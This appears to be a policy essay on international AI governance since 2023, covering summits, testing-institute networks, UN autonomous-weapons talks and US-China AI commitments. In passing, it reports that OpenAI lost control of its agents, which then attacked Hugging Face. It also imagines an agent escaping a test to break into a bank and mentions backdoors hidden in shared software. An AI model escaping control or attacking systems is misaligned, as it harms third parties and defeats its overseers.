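Governments that tell their own legislators little about military AI have still made promises to one another about AI since 2023, at AI summits, military AI conferences, the UN and meetings between American and Chinese leaders. If framing affects cooperation, a government that changes how it describes AI should also change what it signs.

Signing a summit statement may commit a government to very little. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which governments state a shared goal and pursue it separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The statement that ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed in Seoul in 2024 was an example of coordination. Later that year, the American and British AI safety institutes collaborated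 by jointly testing an OpenAI model.

### Four AI summits

| Summit | Theme | Main step on safety | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Dangers of the most advanced AI | A shared scientific report; a smaller group backed testing before release | China signed the declaration but not the testing statement |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk | China did not sign the ministers' statement |
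| Paris, February 2025 | Investment and AI in the public interest | No new commitment to testing | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and wider access to AI | Voluntary sharing of safety tools | No major power refused |

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU agreed that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Both the United States and China signed, a year after Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Their intense rivalry did not prevent a joint warning, but it may have limited what followed, since only the United States, its partners and the EU backed government testing.

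The Seoul summit produced the most specific promises. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Ministers promised to work on shared risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris, but the statement governments signed there contained none.

President Emmanuel Macron called the Paris meeting an "action" summit and used it to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI. About 60 countries and organisations signed the final statement, including China. The United States refused mainly on economic grounds, while Britain refused because it wanted the statement to say more about security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and warned other countries against AI partnerships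 with authoritarian governments. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security.

In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries signed the summit declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. That was almost three times as many as had signed at Bletchley, but they promised less about dangerous models. India had built the summit around the benefits of AI for poorer countries, and the safety measures were voluntary. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, but the Trump administration could sign the declaration because it did not create any such governance.

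### The network of testing institutes

Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to connect their AI safety institutes. The resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its ten members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

The members soon began testing models together. Bucknall and colleagues report that they used Britain's Inspect software and Singapore's Moonshot for a pilot exercise. By mid-2025 they had moved on to AI agents, checking in several languages whether the agents leaked private information or helped with fraud and cyberattacks.

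In December 2025 the network's members dropped "safety" from its name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. The Trump administration kept the United States in the network, which still had ten members in July 2026. The technical work continued after the name changed, as it had at the American and British institutes. The focus on "measurement" in the new name may even have made the network easier for Trump's officials to defend.

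China has never been a member. Most members are American allies or close partners, and joint testing requires them to show each other how they find a model's weaknesses. Rivalry has therefore affected who may take part in testing more than who may sign a declaration about it.

### Conferences on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of conferences, known as REAIM, on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. None of the documents is legally binding.

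| Conference | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | No | No |

The number of signatories fell sharply in 2026, but some governments may have objected to details of the text, which had become more demanding. In The Hague, governments signed a general call to action, while in A Coruña they considered 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and clear chains of command.

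The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want limits but fear restricting themselves while an adversary does not. This is close to the reasoning in the race model. The American refusal fits that reasoning, because it came less than a month after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued his AI strategy, which put speed first. China fits less well, because it stopped endorsing the documents in 2024 with no comparable change in how its leaders described military AI.

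### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Before the November 2026 conference, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control.

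Most states wanted a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes how 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October. They proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year. Britain did not support the statement. The United States largely preferred to let each state apply its own controls in line with existing humanitarian law. It had also proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

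*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal's wording changed through the last night. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, marking them as still in dispute. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the promise of a binding protocol. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

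States now have until 2028 to draw up an instrument whose legal force they have yet to decide. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be viewed optimistically or pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The headline of Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) is too strong, because drafting can begin. Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States equally in his headline. But he writes that although both weakened the text earlier in the week, Russia made the decisive objections at the end.

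The American position had hardened before the conference. Under Joe Biden, the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, and under Donald Trump it voted against one in 2025. Russia opposed both. The two countries were rivals in both years, so the change of administration better explains the shift in the American vote.

Military framing does not always rule out restraint. Eight days after Macron's defence council on AI, France was among the 50 states calling for strict negotiations. A government can want powerful military AI and still want rules that apply to every country's weapons, particularly if it expects those rules to allow the systems it is building.

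### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

The American and Chinese governments held their first dedicated AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe the agreement as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but neither government's published account includes that commitment. The agreement as published would allow an AI system to sort missile-warning data if a person decided whether to launch.

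Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments published matching commitments to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Their article appeared a few hours before the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Their claim was still correct, since each government issued its own text, but the commitments were substantive.

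*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used "AI" throughout. This mismatch is a reason to check one government's account of a meeting against the other's, even though the name itself hardly matters.

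At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders said more about AI but put less in writing:

| Point | In writing | Only in officials' words |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Both governments | – |
| Incident channel (September) | Both governments | – |
| Guardrails for AI (November) | – | Trump said both sides saw a need for them |
| AI "always under human control" (November) | China's account | – |
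| People involved in military decisions (November) | Neither government | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |

Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as a firmer deal than Trump's words support.

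Bessent made the claim about military decisions on television the next day, but it appeared in no written statement from the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). His wording was also ambiguous. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that picks out and fires at a single truck would need human involvement under the first wording but might not under the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

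The "major" version would require little change from the Pentagon, whose 2023 directive already requires human judgment over the use of force while allowing autonomous weapons. Bessent spoke on the last scheduled day of the Geneva conference, where American diplomats were resisting binding rules on the same subject. His pledge is compatible with their position only if it is a political assurance without verification.

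It is also unclear, Berkowitz notes, which incidents would be serious enough for officials to use the incident channel, or what each side would tell the other. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and broke into a Chinese bank, the United States might treat this as a company's mistake, while China might suspect an attack. A call could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but only if officials in Washington knew about the escape. They might not, since OpenAI itself took days to learn that it had lost control of its agents in July.

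At the September summit, the US and China also promised to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries, according to a Chinese foreign ministry statement that ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes as light on details. The memorandum may do as much for AI safety as the AI channel, because officers could use it whether or not they knew that software had caused an incident.

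### China's proposals for a world body

While it talks to Washington, China also wants a wider system of AI governance. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and his government published an action plan for global AI governance. The 2023 initiative and the 2025 plan are separate documents, although Davutoğlu calls the plan by the initiative's name.

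Chinese officials promote the organisation largely as a way to spread the benefits of AI, especially to developing countries. The action plan also calls for risk assessment and a widely accepted safety framework. Neither requires China to open its laboratories to foreign inspectors. An organisation based in Shanghai would give Chinese officials more influence over common standards, which is consistent with Davutoğlu's argument about China's search for legitimacy. The United States and its allies also gain influence from a testing network that excludes China.

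China does not present its own organisation as a replacement for the UN. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson said the UN should remain the main channel for AI governance, alongside talks with the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The next month, Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026). The Trump administration is willing to discuss incidents with China but rejects global governance, so the incident channel is one of the few ideas both governments can accept.

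### Safety work that rivals can share

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Bucknall and colleagues use such cases to ask which AI safety work would be similarly safe to share. They identify four risks:

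- Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety techniques also improve performance.
- It could help a rival catch up with the leader.
- It could reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- It could let a partner do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these risks to four kinds of work:

| Work | Example | Main difficulty |
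|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors might learn about a data centre's hardware and defences |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States might push standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner might use it to build dangerous systems |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's hacking ability | Methods that reveal a model's full ability can also improve it |

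They judge that verification and protocols are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification can confirm a claim without revealing much else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory and take photographs, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors confirm the size of a training run without seeing the model.

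Sharing evaluation methods could help a rival, because the techniques testers need to find out the worst a model could do could also improve the rival's own models. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many questions. Tests for bias or false claims are easier to share because they reveal little about weapons or computer defences.

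These rankings are expert judgments, not measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of each kind of work, so cooperation on an easy subject might do little good. The record since 2023 fits their analysis fairly well. Allies have tested models together, while the United States and China have agreed on a channel for incidents, which is closer to a protocol than to joint testing. To make the channel useful, the two governments would have to agree on which incidents count, what information to share and who should receive it, all of which Bucknall and colleagues say any incident standard must specify.

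Researchers cooperate more easily than their governments do. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and stayed there through 2022, although most of these papers had no foreign co-author. Universities may therefore be able to develop inspection methods before governments are ready to use them.

### Do rivalry and fear explain the record?

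Military rivalry seems to limit the depth of agreements more than their number. The United States and China signed the Bletchley declaration, agreed on human control of nuclear weapons and promised to set up the incident channel while competing for military advantage. But nothing they have agreed on includes inspections or penalties. In A Coruña and Geneva, the leading military powers mostly held back from more detailed promises about weapons.

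The strongest evidence that shared fear leads to cooperation comes from September 2026. The talks in May had produced nothing, but two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for such incidents. The timing suggests that the incidents contributed to the agreement but doesn't prove it, since the leaders had already been discussing guardrails and wanted better relations generally.

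The United States and China could agree on a telephone line without agreeing about the largest dangers of AI, because the line would not slow either country's research. ChinaTechNews.com reports that Trump had called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called an American executive's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Each government suspected that talk of catastrophe was a trick to slow it down.

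For fear to produce an agreement, the governments that would give something up must also share it. Most states at the UN feared autonomous weapons enough to want a treaty, but they could not impose one on Russia or the United States. Nuclear weapons are different because each side can destroy the other, so each gains directly when its rival keeps a person in control of them.

Some of the clearest objections to cooperation were economic. Vance defended the AI industry in Paris, and Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither objection depended on a military argument. Bessent said that competition had "nothing to do" with the understanding on military decisions.

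The dispute over advanced AI chips is harder to classify because the same chips can be used to run a factory's software or plan an attack. US limits on China's access to them therefore protect both American companies' lead and American military power. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened these limits, including on chips that China rents in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders left the dispute unresolved. Xi has urged the two countries not to "guard against each other" in AI, according to *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (Xinhua, 2026). Doing so would mean relaxing the chip limits, so his appeal for cooperation on AI also serves China's economic interests.
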